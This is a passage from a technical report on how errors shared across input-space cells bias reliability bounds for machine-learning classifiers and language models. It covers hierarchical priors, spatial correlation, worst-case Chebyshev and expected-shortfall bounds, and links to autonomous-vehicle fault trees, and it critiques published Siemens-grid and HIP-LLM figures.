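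The labels of empty cells are a more serious source of shared error. 10,000 data points can occupy at most 16% of the 62,500 cells, and the rest get their labels from the classifier's own majority vote. The vote fails in the regions of very bad performance that Dong and colleagues mention, and a slightly misplaced decision boundary is enough to create such a region.

Suppose the true boundary between two classes is a horizontal line, the classifier has learned a line 0.02 higher, and demands are spread evenly over the square. The classifier is wrong everywhere in the strip between the two lines, so its pmi is 0.02. The strip is five cells high. In an empty cell wholly inside the strip, all the predictions agree, so the vote gives a failure probability of zero. Predictions disagree only in the row of 250 cells that the learned line cuts through. If the line crosses this row at a random height,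 the minority prediction covers a quarter of each cell on average. The model estimates a pmi of 250 × 0.25/62,500, or 0.001, a twentieth of the true value.

Halving the side of the cells would halve the estimate to about 0.0005, even though the classifier would be the same. Labelled data would help only a little. If 3,000 labelled points were spread evenly over the square, about 60 would fall in the strip. They would correct at most 60 of the strip's 1,250 cells and add about 0.001 to the estimate.

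The weights and the labels come from the same dataset, so the errors in the two factors of each product are linked. Where the dataset happens to have a gap, the estimated weights are too low and more cells depend on the vote. The classifier may also have learned least there if its training data had the same gap. The weight and the failure probability are then both underestimated, so their product is too low on average as well as more variable.

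Finally, assuming that inputs are uniformly distributed within every cell can cause a shared error, though the assumption is nearly harmless on the two-dimensional grid. For images, Dong and colleagues conjecture that inputs in the same cell are so close together that they differ only by noise, which a uniform distribution can represent. They add that real variations, such as changes in lighting, may follow another distribution and that a safety case has to justify the choice of distribution.

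A wrong choice of noise usually affects many cells at once. Suppose uniform noise reveals only half the failures that real variation would cause in each cell of the three-cell classifier. The estimate is 0.0067 and the upper bound is 0.0086, but the true pmi is 0.0134. With ten times as many tests and the same failure rates, the bound would fall to 0.0073, even further below the true value.

### Putting the covariances back

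The covariance of two cell contributions is their correlation times the product of their standard deviations. In the three-cell example with known weights, the contributions have standard deviations of 0.00070, 0.00050 and 0.00047. If every pair has the same correlation $r$, the variance of the total is

$$V[\hat\lambda] = \sum_i s_i^2 + 2r\sum_{i<j}s_is_j ,$$

where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of contribution $i$.

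| Correlation between cells | Standard deviation of the total | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00098 | 0.0086 |
| 0.1 | 0.00107 | 0.0088 |
| 0.5 | 0.00137 | 0.0094 |
| 1 | 0.00167 | 0.0100 |

Under perfect correlation, the standard deviations add. No set of correlations can give a higher total, so the worst bound for this classifier is 16% above the one that assumes independence.

A fine grid is much more sensitive. For $m$ cells whose contributions all have standard deviation $s$, there are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, and the formula becomes

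$$V[\hat\lambda] = m s^2\,[1+(m-1)r] .$$

The correlation multiplies the standard deviation by the square root of the factor in brackets. That factor is the design effect from the video example, with cells in place of frames. With 62,500 cells, a correlation of only 0.001 increases the standard deviation eightfold.

That figure assumes that every cell contributes equally to the variance, which is unlikely. A cell that passes all its tests has an estimated variance of zero, so its covariance with any other cell is also zero. The failure probabilities of the cells in the Siemens grid add up to 186. If failing cells err on a quarter of their inputs on average, as in the row cut by a straight boundary, only about 745 cells have nonzero variance and can contribute covariance.

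The next table applies both cell counts to the Siemens example. It assumes that the published variance column really holds standard deviations, so the total has a standard deviation of 0.000004 under independence.

| Correlation | Increase in standard deviation, 62,500 cells | 97.5% bound | Increase in standard deviation, 745 cells | 97.5% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.00490 | 1 | 0.00490 |
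| 0.001 | 8.0 | 0.00495 | 1.3 | 0.00490 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 0.00509 | 2.9 | 0.00491 |
| 0.1 | 79 | 0.00551 | 8.7 | 0.00496 |
| 1 | 250 | 0.00685 | 27 | 0.00511 |

The published margin above the mean is so small that increasing it eightfold raises the bound by only 1%. Perfect correlation across the whole grid raises the bound by 40%, to 0.0069, which is the highest value that covariances could produce from the published standard deviation, however unequal the cells are. If the column does hold variances, this limit would be far higher.

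The size of the correlation depends on its cause, and it can be calculated when the cause is the density fit. Suppose 1,000 data points are spread evenly over the square and the classifier fails only in one row of 250 cells across the middle, where each cell has a known failure probability of 0.75. The pmi is then 0.003. If we ignore the left and right edges, the standard deviation of each weight is about 3% of its value. Adding the variances as if the weights were independent gives a standard deviation of 0.000006 for the pmi.

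The correct figure follows from writing the total as an average over data points instead of a sum over cells:

$$\sum_i \hat w_i\lambda_i \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} g(X_j), \qquad g(X_j) = \int \lambda(x)\,\frac{1}{h^2}K\!\left(\frac{x-X_j}{h}\right)dx .$$

Here $\lambda(x)$ is the failure probability of the cell that contains $x$, so $g(X_j)$ is the amount of failure probability under the hill around data point $j$. The data points are independent, so the variance of the total is $V[g(X)]/n$, which includes every covariance between the weights. The standard deviation is 0.000063, about ten times what it would be if the weights were independent. The average correlation between weights in the row is 0.43. But the upper bound rises only from 0.00301 to 0.00312, because 1,000 points are enough to estimate the total weight of the row to within about 2%.

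A shared error in the failure probabilities can have a larger effect, because it may add uncertainty that none of the cell variances includes. Suppose an unknown common factor multiplies all the cell failure probabilities, and the assessor thinks it is about 1 with a standard deviation of 20%. The total also has a standard deviation of 20%, however many cells or tests there are. For the Siemens example this is 0.00098, and the upper bound becomes 0.0068. The assessor has to justify the 20% with outside evidence, because repeated tests with the same generator and labels cannot reveal it.

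### The test errors lie above the bounds

An error with a known direction is a bias, and widening the variance is an indirect way to allow for it. The table in both Liverpool papers (Zhao and colleagues; Dong and colleagues) contains evidence of bias. For all three synthetic datasets, the classifier's error rate on test data is higher than the 97.5% bound on the pmi.

| Dataset | Test error | Printed 97.5% bound | Test error divided by bound | Highest bound from any covariances |
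|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 0.0180 | 0.0049 | 3.7 | 0.0069 |
| Sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.0083 | 9.6 | 0.0152 |
| Dense data | 0.0079 | 0.0053 | 1.5 | 0.0072 |

The last column shows the same calculation with perfect correlation for each grid, again treating the values in the variance column as standard deviations. The test error is higher than this limit in every row, so restoring the covariances cannot make the two figures agree.

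Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to robustness. In the Siemens example, the average cell failure probability is much lower than the test error, so they infer that the classifier is robust. Their model relies mainly on robustness evidence, so its result is close to that average. They describe the pmi as a middle point between the average and the test error, and say the three figures agree better for the dense dataset because it has more data. They summarise the idea as "DL reliability = generalisability × robustness", where DL is deep learning. The test error measures how well the classifier generalises to new points, and the cell tests measure how it behaves around known ones.

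This explanation does not fit their definition of the pmi. As with the image datasets, the error on test points drawn at random from the profile is an unbiased estimate of the pmi. This error already reflects robustness, because a classifier that fails on small variations of familiar inputs will fail on test points that are such variations. The test error and the weighted sum therefore estimate the same quantity. If they differ by more than chance allows, at least one is biased.

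Under the rules of the Siemens competition, an assessor draws all the data points from one probability distribution and labels them correctly according to a fixed region of the square. The classes do not overlap. A random share of the points, kept out of training, therefore estimates the pmi directly. Yet in more than half of the entries, validation on fresh points gave worse results than the team's own estimate. Changes in the distribution, wrong labels and overlapping classes cannot explain these differences.

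The other two datasets have no such rules, and their points might not represent any real profile. But this would not explain the gap either, because the model fits its weights to the data it has. If the test points come from the same source, both figures describe the same distribution, whether or not it matches real use. The comparison would be invalid only if someone had selected the test points differently, for example by taking more from near the boundary.

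### Could the gap be chance?

A small test set can have a high error rate by chance. Dong and colleagues give no test-set sizes for the synthetic datasets, but the rounded error rates set lower limits on the sizes. The smallest test set with an error rate that rounds to 0.0180 has 111 points, two of them misclassified. If the true pmi were equal to the printed bound of 0.0049, a test set of this size would contain two or more errors about 10% of the time.

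However, a test set that small is unlikely. The training error of 0.0005 requires at least 1,819 training points, so 111 test points would be only 6% of the data. The next table gives the chance of an error rate at least as high as the reported one if the pmi equalled the bound.

| Dataset | Smallest possible test set | Chance with the smallest set | Chance with about 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
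| Siemens example | 111 | 10% | 0.0004% |
| Sparse data | 25 | 2% | practically zero |
| Dense data | 126 | 48% | 16% |

For the dense dataset, chance is a reasonable explanation unless the test set had several thousand points. For the sparse dataset, chance is an unlikely explanation even with 25 test points, and with 100 the probability of getting the result by chance would be about two in a million. The Siemens example lies between these two, and with 500 test points that probability would be 0.1%.

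The error in the Siemens estimate seems to come from the estimated cell weights. The average cell failure probability is 0.002982, so for the weighted sum to reach 0.018, demands would have to be six times as frequent in the failing cells as in an average cell. The kernel keeps every estimated weight below about four times the average, so the weighted sum could not have exceeded 0.012, wherever the data points lay.

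So either the true profile has a peak near the class boundary that is too narrow for the kernel, or the cell failure probabilities are too low. The second seems more likely, because cross-validation would tend to choose a narrower kernel for a sharp peak, and voting produces low failure probabilities whenever the learned boundary is slightly out of place.

The model also gives a single observed failure less weight than the test set does. In a test set of 1,000 points, each misclassified point represents 0.001 of all demands. If the model uses the same point to label a cell, the point affects only that cell, which has a weight of at most 0.000064. The empty cells around it keep the labels that the classifier gave them. An error that represents a whole region in the test set therefore counts as an isolated failure in the grid, with at most a fifteenth of the effect on the pmi.

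An assessor could separate the two explanations with the existing data. They would look up the estimated failure probability of the cell containing each test point, set without using the test labels, and average these values over the test points. This needs no density fit, because random test points already fall in the cells as often as demands do. The weights were at fault if the average is near 0.018, and the cell failure probabilities were too low if it stays near 0.005.

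The cell method of Dong and colleagues examines tens of thousands of cells with many tests each, while a test set has only a few hundred or thousand points. The cell method therefore has a smaller variance, but the extra tests do not remove a bias. If the Siemens test set had 1,000 points with 18 errors, the exact 95% confidence interval for the pmi would be about 0.011 to 0.028. This interval is wide, but it excludes every value that the cell method supports.

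### Labels and missing detail in operational records

Assessors can use records of real operation instead of artificial tests, but these records can also contain shared errors. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine records that show when a system failed but not how. Their example is a self-driving vehicle's safety monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a false negative) or by intervening needlessly (a false positive). A record with only the total number of failures does not distinguish the two.

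Salako and Muhammad extend conservative Bayesian inference and find that low-detail data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor makes pessimistic assumptions about the missing details. For cells, a similar loss of detail would hide shared causes. If a record reports four failures in four cells but no causes, the assessor cannot tell whether there were four separate faults or one fault that affects many cells.

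Even with better records, the assessor needs an oracle to judge whether the monitor's decisions were correct. If the monitor allows a manoeuvre and nothing later interferes, the events that follow show whether allowing it was right. If the monitor intervenes, the vehicle brakes and the planned manoeuvre never happens, so a safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary. The assessor then has to simulate what would have happened without the intervention, including how other road users would have reacted. Every apparent false positive depends on such a simulation, so a flaw in the simulator can affect many labels in the same way.

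In Salako and Muhammad's hypothetical record, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions under one set of driving conditions, including two false positives and two false negatives. Treating the decisions as independent random demands gives a 95% upper bound of 0.00018 on the overall failure probability. If 500 of the decisions were interventions and the simulator wrongly judged ten needless ones to be necessary, the correct number of failures would be 14 and the bound would be 0.00044. Salako and Muhammad leave uncertainty about the labels out of their model, and they describe independence between decisions as at best an approximation.

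## How can dependence between cells be modelled or bounded?

An assessor who doubts that cell errors are independent can either model the dependence or calculate the highest bound that any form of dependence could produce. Modelling usually gives the smaller of the two bounds, but that bound is only as reliable as the model.

### Cells with a shared, uncertain average

A hierarchical prior connects cells through hyperparameters, which are unknown quantities that describe a whole group of cells. The usual version has two. The average failure probability in the group is $\mu$, and $\nu$ measures how closely the cells cluster around it. The model has three levels:

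- The assessor gives $\mu$ and $\nu$ prior distributions of their own.
- For given values of $\mu$ and $\nu$, the cell failure probabilities are independent, and each has the distribution Beta($\mu\nu$, $(1-\mu)\nu$).
- For a given cell failure probability, the number of failures in the cell's tests is binomial.

The Beta distribution acts like $\nu$ imaginary tests of the cell, of which $\mu\nu$ fail. If $r_i$ of $n_i$ real tests fail, and $\mu$ and $\nu$ are known, the expected failure probability is

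$$E[\lambda_i \mid \mu,\nu,r_i] = \frac{\mu\nu + r_i}{\nu+n_i}.$$

Partial pooling moves each cell's estimate from its own observed failure rate toward the group average, and moves it further when the cell has fewer tests. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (2009) describes it as a compromise between treating all groups as identical and estimating each one separately.

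Evidence from one cell shifts the estimates for the others because it changes the assessor's belief about $\mu$. Suppose $\nu$ is 1,000 and $\mu$ is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.01, so every cell has an expected failure probability of 0.0055. One cell then passes 1,000 tests. That result is about 526 times more likely if $\mu$ is 0.001 than if it is 0.01, so the expected failure probability of an untested cell falls to 0.0010. If the first cell had failed ten of its tests, it would have risen to 0.0100. With independent priors, it would stay at 0.0055 in both cases. Tunctürk and colleagues' study of hazard statements contains a real example, in which failures in one group of substances raised the bound for a group with none.

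Uncertainty about the shared average does not cancel when the assessor adds up the cells. If the weights are known, the variance of the pmi before any tests is

$$V[\lambda] = V[\mu] + E\!\left[\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\nu+1}\right]\sum_i w_i^2 .$$

The first term, $V[\mu]$, is also the covariance between any two cells. Its coefficient is one because the weights sum to one. The other term, which comes from differences between cells, shrinks as the weights spread over more of them. *What are the most important statistical ideas of the past 50 years?* (2020) makes the same connection more generally, noting that a multilevel, or hierarchical, model can be seen as a way of specifying covariances.

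The next table uses a Beta(1, 999) prior for $\mu$, a known $\nu$ of 1,000 and equal weights. The last column keeps the same uncertainty for each cell but assumes the cells are independent.

| Number of cells | Standard deviation of the pmi, shared average | Standard deviation of the pmi, independent cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
| 100 | 0.0010 | 0.00014 |
| 62,500 | 0.0010 | 0.000006 |

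This prior also corrects one of the errors described earlier. With an independent Beta(1, 999) prior on each of 62,500 cells and one test per cell, 125 failures gave an upper bound of 0.00101, although the true pmi was 0.002. With the shared average, the same 125 failures give a posterior mean of 0.0020 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.0023. The prior on $\mu$ is equivalent to only 1,000 imaginary tests in total, instead of 1,000 in every cell.

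An assessor can learn nothing about $\nu$ from one test per cell, because each test fails with probability $\mu$ however much the cells vary. Learning how similar the cells are requires repeated tests in the same cells. The shared average matters less as those tests accumulate. With $n$ tests in every cell, any remaining uncertainty about that average is multiplied by $\nu/(\nu+n)$ in the total, which is a tenth when $\nu$ is 1,000 and $n$ is 9,000.

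### Domains and subdomains of language-model tasks

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this structure to language models under the name HIP-LLM. It divides tasks into domains, such as coding and law, and each domain into subdomains, such as Python and C++. Subdomains in the same domain share $\mu$ and $\nu$. HIP-LLM gives each domain its own hyperparameters and treats domains as independent, on the grounds that coding and law draw on largely different skills and training data.

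The method works with success probabilities instead of failure probabilities. If $\theta_{ij}$ is the success probability in subdomain $j$ of domain $i$, the totals are

$$p_i = \sum_j \Omega_{ij}\theta_{ij}, \qquad p_L = \sum_i W_i p_i .$$

The weight $\Omega_{ij}$ is a subdomain's share of its domain, and $W_i$ is a domain's share of overall use. Both sets of weights sum to one, so $1-p_L$ is the usual weighted sum of failure probabilities, calculated in two stages.

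The prior on $\mu_i$ is Beta($a_i$, $b_i$), and the prior on $\nu_i$ is a Gamma distribution with mean $c_i/d_i$. The assessor supplies a range for each of the four parameters. Each combination of values within these ranges gives a prior and a corresponding posterior, and the envelope is the lowest and highest posterior probabilities at each value of $p_L$.

In one example, an assessor expects a success probability between 0.8 and 0.9, with confidence equivalent to 30 to 100 observations. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues translate this into $a$ between 8 and 18, $b$ between 2 and 4, $c$ between 3 and 10, and $d$ = 0.1. The prior mean is $a/(a+b)$, which is 0.8 for (8, 2) and 0.9 for (18, 2). But the ranges also allow (8, 4), with a mean of 0.67, so the set of priors is wider than the stated belief.

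The computed envelope can also be too narrow, because the true extremes may lie among combinations that the program doesn't try. In the standard set-up, it samples 160 parameter combinations for each of two domains and uses at most 512 of the 25,600 possible pairs.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four language models on two coding benchmarks, MBPP (basic Python) and DS-1000 (data science), and two reasoning benchmarks, BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and RACE-H. They set the weights in proportion to benchmark size, which gives coding 14.9% of the total. The last column below applies these weights directly to the published success rates.

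| Model | MBPP | DS-1000 | BoolQ | RACE-H | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.440 | 0.490 | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.471 | 0.420 | 0.909 | 0.552 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.450 | 0.493 | 0.900 | 0.840 | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.447 | 0.483 | 0.883 | 0.859 | 0.81 |

GPT-4o is the most sensitive to the profile. If the share of RACE-H in the reasoning domain rises from 10% to 90%, its success probability there falls from 0.87 to 0.59. For Sonnet 4.5, it falls only from 0.89 to 0.85.

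The published posteriors do not match these success rates. The paper ranks GPT-4o second overall, close behind Sonnet 4.5, and gives every model an expected success probability between about 0.80 and 0.87 on a single task. In the table, GPT-4o has a success rate of 0.68, the lowest of the four. The prior cannot explain the difference, because its mean strength is at most 25 imaginary observations per subdomain and the smallest benchmark has 257 tasks. At least one set of figures must be wrong, so the envelopes are weak evidence about these particular models.

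### Does partial pooling widen the interval?

HIP-LLM builds on *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for analysing AI evaluations with nested structure. HiBayES uses hierarchical generalised linear models, which typically represent the log-odds of success as a sum of effects for the model, the domain and the subdomain. It also uses partial pooling, but with a single uninformative prior, so it gives a single posterior. It has no explicit weights for operational use, so the benchmark's mix of questions acts as the operational profile.

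Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated data with a known overall success probability of 0.5860. The data covered two domains with two subdomains each. The smaller of two datasets had between 100 and 1,000 tests per subdomain, and the table shows its results with the correct operational weights.

| Method | Posterior median | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
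| Independent uniform priors | 0.5782 | 0.5486–0.6062 | 0.058 |
| HiBayES | 0.5750 | 0.5459–0.6011 | 0.055 |
| HIP-LLM | 0.5738–0.5816 | 0.5446–0.6100 | 0.065 |

All three intervals contain the true value. The HIP-LLM interval is the widest because it covers many priors, and the HiBayES interval is slightly narrower than the one from independent priors. Modelling dependence did not widen the HiBayES interval because each subdomain had enough tests to determine its own success probability. The experiment therefore does not show how either method would perform on a grid with thousands of lightly tested cells, where the choice between shared and independent priors matters most. It also gives only one result for each setting, so it cannot show how often the intervals contain the true value.

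For the larger dataset, some of the printed HIP-LLM results are impossible. With the correct weights, the medians lie between 0.5784 and 0.5797, but the 90% interval starts at 0.5832. The interval should extend from the lowest 5th percentile to the highest 95th percentile among the posteriors in the set, so it must contain every median.

A grid would also need much more computation. The timing experiments went up to 12 domains, or 40 subdomains per domain, and the worst-case time grows with the square of the number of subdomains. Two domains are too few to test the assumption that domains are independent. If they are not, the standard deviation of a total over two domains is too low by a factor of at most $\sqrt2$. An assessor who suspects a link between two domains can treat them as subdomains of one larger domain, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest.

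Other work supports hierarchical models for AI evaluations more generally. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that ignoring the hierarchy biased performance estimates. On a benchmark of agent tasks, hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups.

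The binomial level of these models can still be wrong. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than a binomial distribution predicts, especially for agents. Adding a parameter for this extra variation markedly improved their model's fit on AIME 2025, a mathematics benchmark, and Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark. A hierarchical prior describes similarity between cells, so it does not correct for correlated outcomes within a cell.

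### Vehicles in different driving conditions

*Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) applies the combination of Beta and Dirichlet priors described earlier to the probability of an accident per mile, with driving conditions in place of cells. A "black-box" model, by contrast, ignores the conditions and uses only the total miles and accidents.

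Popov applies both models to an invented fleet that drives 500 miles without an accident. Before the drive, the five conditions were expected to make up 10%, 10%, 40%, 30% and 10% of the miles. The first condition, the most dangerous, had an expected accident probability of 0.0066 per mile and accounted for 127 of the 500 miles. The next table also includes conservative Bayesian inference, which uses only the totals and a single prior belief about each limit.

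| | Probability that the rate is at most 0.001 | At most 0.002 | At most 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drive | 0.028 | 0.412 | 0.821 |
| After, separate conditions | 0.023 | 0.361 | 0.763 |
| After, black-box model | 0.054 | 0.560 | 0.912 |
| After, conservative Bayesian inference | 0.028 | 0.536 | 0.926 |

With separate conditions, 500 miles without an accident make the assessor less confident, entirely because the profile changes. The expected accident probability falls in every condition, but the expected share of the dangerous one rises from 10% to 23%, so the overall expected probability rises from 0.0023 to 0.0025. If the profile had stayed the same, the overall probability would have fallen to 0.0020. The pessimistic result is therefore sensible only if the 500 miles represent future use. If the testers deliberately drove in dangerous conditions, the assessor should not use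 those miles to update the profile.

This model accounts for a changing profile but not for dependence between failure probabilities. Popov assumes that they are independent and calls this "a strong assumption which needs validation". He also notes that a black-box model implies the opposite extreme, because each mile changes the estimate for every condition as if the vehicle had driven it in all of them. Copulas, functions that combine separate distributions into a joint one, could represent dependence between these extremes. However, the assessor would have to justify their parameters, and Popov leaves that problem to future work.

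The companion paper *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) proposes that vehicles share their accident data. The whole fleet's records update the accident probability in each condition, while each vehicle's own log updates its profile. In the paper's invented fleet, one vehicle drove 7 of its 100 miles in the most dangerous condition and another drove 45. Combining the fleet's accident probabilities with each vehicle's profile would give them expected accident probabilities of 0.0019 and 0.0026. Sharing data reduces uncertainty much faster than keeping separate records, but an error in the fleet's figures then affects every vehicle.

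### Cells that resemble their neighbours

Domains and driving conditions divide cells into groups with sharp edges. In a spatial model, the similarity between two cells instead declines gradually with the distance between them. The best-known example is the Gaussian process, in which the values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution. A common choice for the correlation between two points at distance $d$ is

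$$\rho(d) = e^{-d^2/(2\ell^2)},$$

where the length $\ell$ determines how far the similarity extends. Failure probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so the assessor would model their log-odds and convert back.

Even a short correlation length greatly reduces the number of effectively independent cells. The table shows the effect on the average of 62,500 cells in a unit square, assuming their errors have this correlation and equal standard deviations.

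| Correlation length | Equivalent number of independent cells | Standard deviation relative to independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,620 | 6 times larger |
| 0.05 | 69 | 30 times larger |
| 0.1 | 19 | 58 times larger |

A correlation length of 0.05 covers only about a dozen cells of the Siemens grid, but it reduces the grid to the equivalent of 69 independent cells. If the Siemens estimates had this correlation, the published margin above the mean would grow from 0.000008 to 0.00024.

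The assessor has to choose or estimate the length, and one length may not suit the whole space. The failure probability of a classifier can jump at a class boundary and hardly change elsewhere, whereas a simple Gaussian process assumes the same smoothness everywhere. For images, the assessor also needs a measure of distance that reflects how similarly the classifier treats two inputs. Pixel distance is a poor measure, because a small shift of an object can change thousands of pixels. Computation is also difficult, because the covariance matrix for 62,500 cells has 3.9 billion entries and takes up about 31 gigabytes. Assessors therefore normally use approximations.

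Spatial smoothing can also reinforce the labelling error described in the previous section, because a Gaussian process would use the false passes near a misplaced class boundary as evidence that the neighbouring cells are safe too.

### When the groups are wrong

Grouping unlike cells can hide a dangerous one. Suppose the third cell of the three-cell classifier represents fog, with a weight of 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.10. It has ten tests and one failure. The assessor puts it in a group with many clear-weather cells, whose records have established that $\mu$ is about 0.001 and $\nu$ about 1,000. Partial pooling then gives fog an expected failure probability of

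$$\frac{0.001\times1000+1}{1000+10} = 0.002 .$$

A separate uniform prior would have given 2/12, or 0.17. With the true values for the other two cells, the pooled estimate for fog gives a pmi of 0.0018 instead of 0.0067. In a large group, one unusual cell has little influence on $\nu$, so the model barely adapts.

Splitting related cells into separate groups causes the opposite problem. If 62,500 cells share an average with a standard deviation of 0.001, the pmi has about the same standard deviation. An assessor who divides them into 250 equal groups with independent averages reduces the pmi's standard deviation to 0.00006, even though the classifier is the same.

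*Group Heterogeneity Assessment for Multilevel Models* (2020) states that ignoring group structure typically leads to biased and badly calibrated estimates, and proposes a way to assess from the data how much groups differ. This requires enough tests in each group. When failures are rare, most cells will have no observed failures, and ten tests without a failure in a cell are compatible with almost any grouping.

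### Bounds without a model of dependence

The assessor can avoid choosing a model by assuming the worst about every covariance. Let $s_i$ be the standard deviation of the contribution $P_i = \hat w_i\hat\lambda_i$. A correlation cannot be greater than 1, so $\mathrm{Cov}(P_i,P_j) \le s_is_j$, and therefore

$$V\!\left[\sum_i P_i\right] \le \sum_i s_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j}s_is_j = \Big(\sum_i s_i\Big)^2 .$$

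In the worst case, the standard deviations $s_i$ of the cells' contributions add. With $m$ cells, their sum is at most $\sqrt m$ times the standard deviation for independent contributions, with equality when all the $s_i$ are equal.

The Siemens example has a mean of 0.004891. If the published column is again read as standard deviations, the worst-case standard deviation of the total is 250 × 0.000004 = 0.001. Still assuming a normal distribution gives the upper bound of 0.0069 from the previous section, but the central limit theorem no longer justifies that assumption when the contributions may be strongly dependent.

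The one-sided Chebyshev inequality requires only a mean and a standard deviation $\sigma$. To derive it, take any $c > 0$. If the pmi is at least $t$ above its mean $M$, then $(\lambda-M+c)^2$ is at least $(t+c)^2$, so

$$P(\lambda \ge M+t) \le \frac{E[(\lambda-M+c)^2]}{(t+c)^2} = \frac{\sigma^2+c^2}{(t+c)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $c = \sigma^2/t$, where it equals $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+t^2)$. Setting this to 0.025 gives $t = \sqrt{39}\,\sigma = 6.24\sigma$, and the bound becomes 0.004891 + 0.006245 = 0.0111.

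An assessor who does not trust the standard deviation either can use Markov's inequality. The probability that a non-negative quantity is at least $t$ is at most its mean divided by $t$. The 97.5% bound is therefore 0.004891/0.025, or 0.196.

| Confidence | Normal distribution | One-sided Chebyshev | Markov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0065 | 0.0092 | 0.098 |
| 97.5% | 0.0069 | 0.0111 | 0.196 |
| 99% | 0.0072 | 0.0148 | 0.489 |
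| 99.9% | 0.0080 | 0.0365 | none below 1 |

The differences grow with the confidence level because the mean and standard deviation only weakly constrain the far tail of a distribution. Markov's bound also needs a Bayesian interpretation, with 0.004891 as the posterior mean. In a frequentist analysis, the estimate is random and the pmi is fixed, so Markov's inequality limits how often the estimate is far too high, but the assessor needs to know how often it is far too low. Chebyshev's inequality works in both analyses, as long as the estimate is unbiased and its standard deviation is correct.

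### Worst-case sums in finance

Banks and insurers face the same problem when they add losses from different sources, such as loans and market prices. They may have a good estimate of each loss distribution but little evidence about how the losses occur together. They commonly measure the total loss by its value at risk, a percentile that corresponds to an upper bound with a stated confidence.

Adding the separate values at risk gives the right answer if all the losses rise and fall together, but this is not always the worst case. Suppose two cells each have a 2% chance of a high failure probability and otherwise never fail. If they are always bad together, the total is high with a probability of 2%, so its 97.5% bound is zero. If they are never bad together, one of them is bad with a probability of 4%, so the 97.5% bound is above zero, even though the total has a smaller standard deviation.

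A related measure, expected shortfall, avoids this problem. It is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, so it is never lower than the 97.5% value at risk. The expected shortfall of a sum is never higher than the sum of its terms' expected shortfalls, whatever the dependence between the terms. The weighted sum of the cells' expected shortfalls is therefore a valid upper bound on the pmi if the assessor knows each cell's posterior.

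For example, if 62,500 equal cells each have the posterior Beta(1, 999), the 97.5th percentile for each cell is 0.0037, and the mean above that percentile is 0.0047.

| Information used | 97.5% upper bound on the pmi |
|---|---|
| Cell posteriors, with independence | 0.0010 |
| Cell posteriors, all rising and falling together | 0.0037 |
| Cell posteriors, any dependence | 0.0047 |
| Cell means and standard deviations, any dependence | 0.0072 |
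| Cell means only | 0.040 |

With this many identical cells, some forms of dependence reach 0.0047, so no method could tighten this bound without further assumptions. Using the full posteriors lowers the bound by about a third compared with Chebyshev's inequality. The published results for the Siemens example do not include a distribution for each cell, so its bound cannot be lowered in this way.

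### Choosing a method

Worst-case addition adds little conservatism when there are few cells. For the three-cell classifier, it raised the bound from 0.0086 to 0.0100. For Popov's five driving conditions, with the initial profile taken as known, it would raise the standard deviation of the prior accident probability by a factor of at most 2.1. An assessor with few cells can therefore often do without a model of dependence.

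A fine grid needs a compromise between assuming that all cells are independent and allowing any dependence. The assessor could divide the Siemens grid into 25 square blocks, allow any dependence within a block and assume independence between blocks. With equal cells, the standard deviation would be at most 50 times the published one instead of 250 times. The normal bound would be 0.0053 and the Chebyshev bound 0.0061. Neighbouring cells on opposite sides of a block edge would still be similar, so the blocks should be much wider than the distance over which errors are related.

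Neither approach removes a bias that affects all the cells. If the test images reveal only half the failures that real inputs would cause, $\mu$ settles at half its true value as tests accumulate, and the hierarchical prior passes the error on to untested cells. A worst-case bound starts from the same biased estimate. In the Siemens example, the test error of 0.0180 exceeds even the Chebyshev bound of 0.0111. Markov's bound of 0.196 covers it, but is too high to be of much use in supporting a safety claim.

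## What does the bound support saying about future demands?

A safety argument usually concerns a whole system, and a classifier's pmi is only one of the figures in it. Dong and colleagues explain how to connect the pmi to the safety argument for a vehicle that uses machine learning. Engineers first look for hazards by asking what would happen if each flow of data inside the vehicle were late, missing or wrong. They then draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident down to the component failures, or basic events, that could cause it.

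For the simulated underwater robot, one branch of the tree starts with a misclassified object, which gives the path planner wrong information. The robot then navigates erratically and comes too close to the equipment it is inspecting. The misclassification is a basic event, and the pmi is its probability if the assessor counts only errors that matter for safety.

Suppose the robot loses its safe distance only if the classifier and a backup fail on the same demand. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the classifier fails on a fraction 0.0049 of demands and the backup on 0.01. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.0049 × 0.01 = 0.000049. But cluttered surroundings may cause both to fail at once. If the backup fails on 20% of the demands on which the classifier fails, the probability is 0.00098, which is 20 times as high as under independence.

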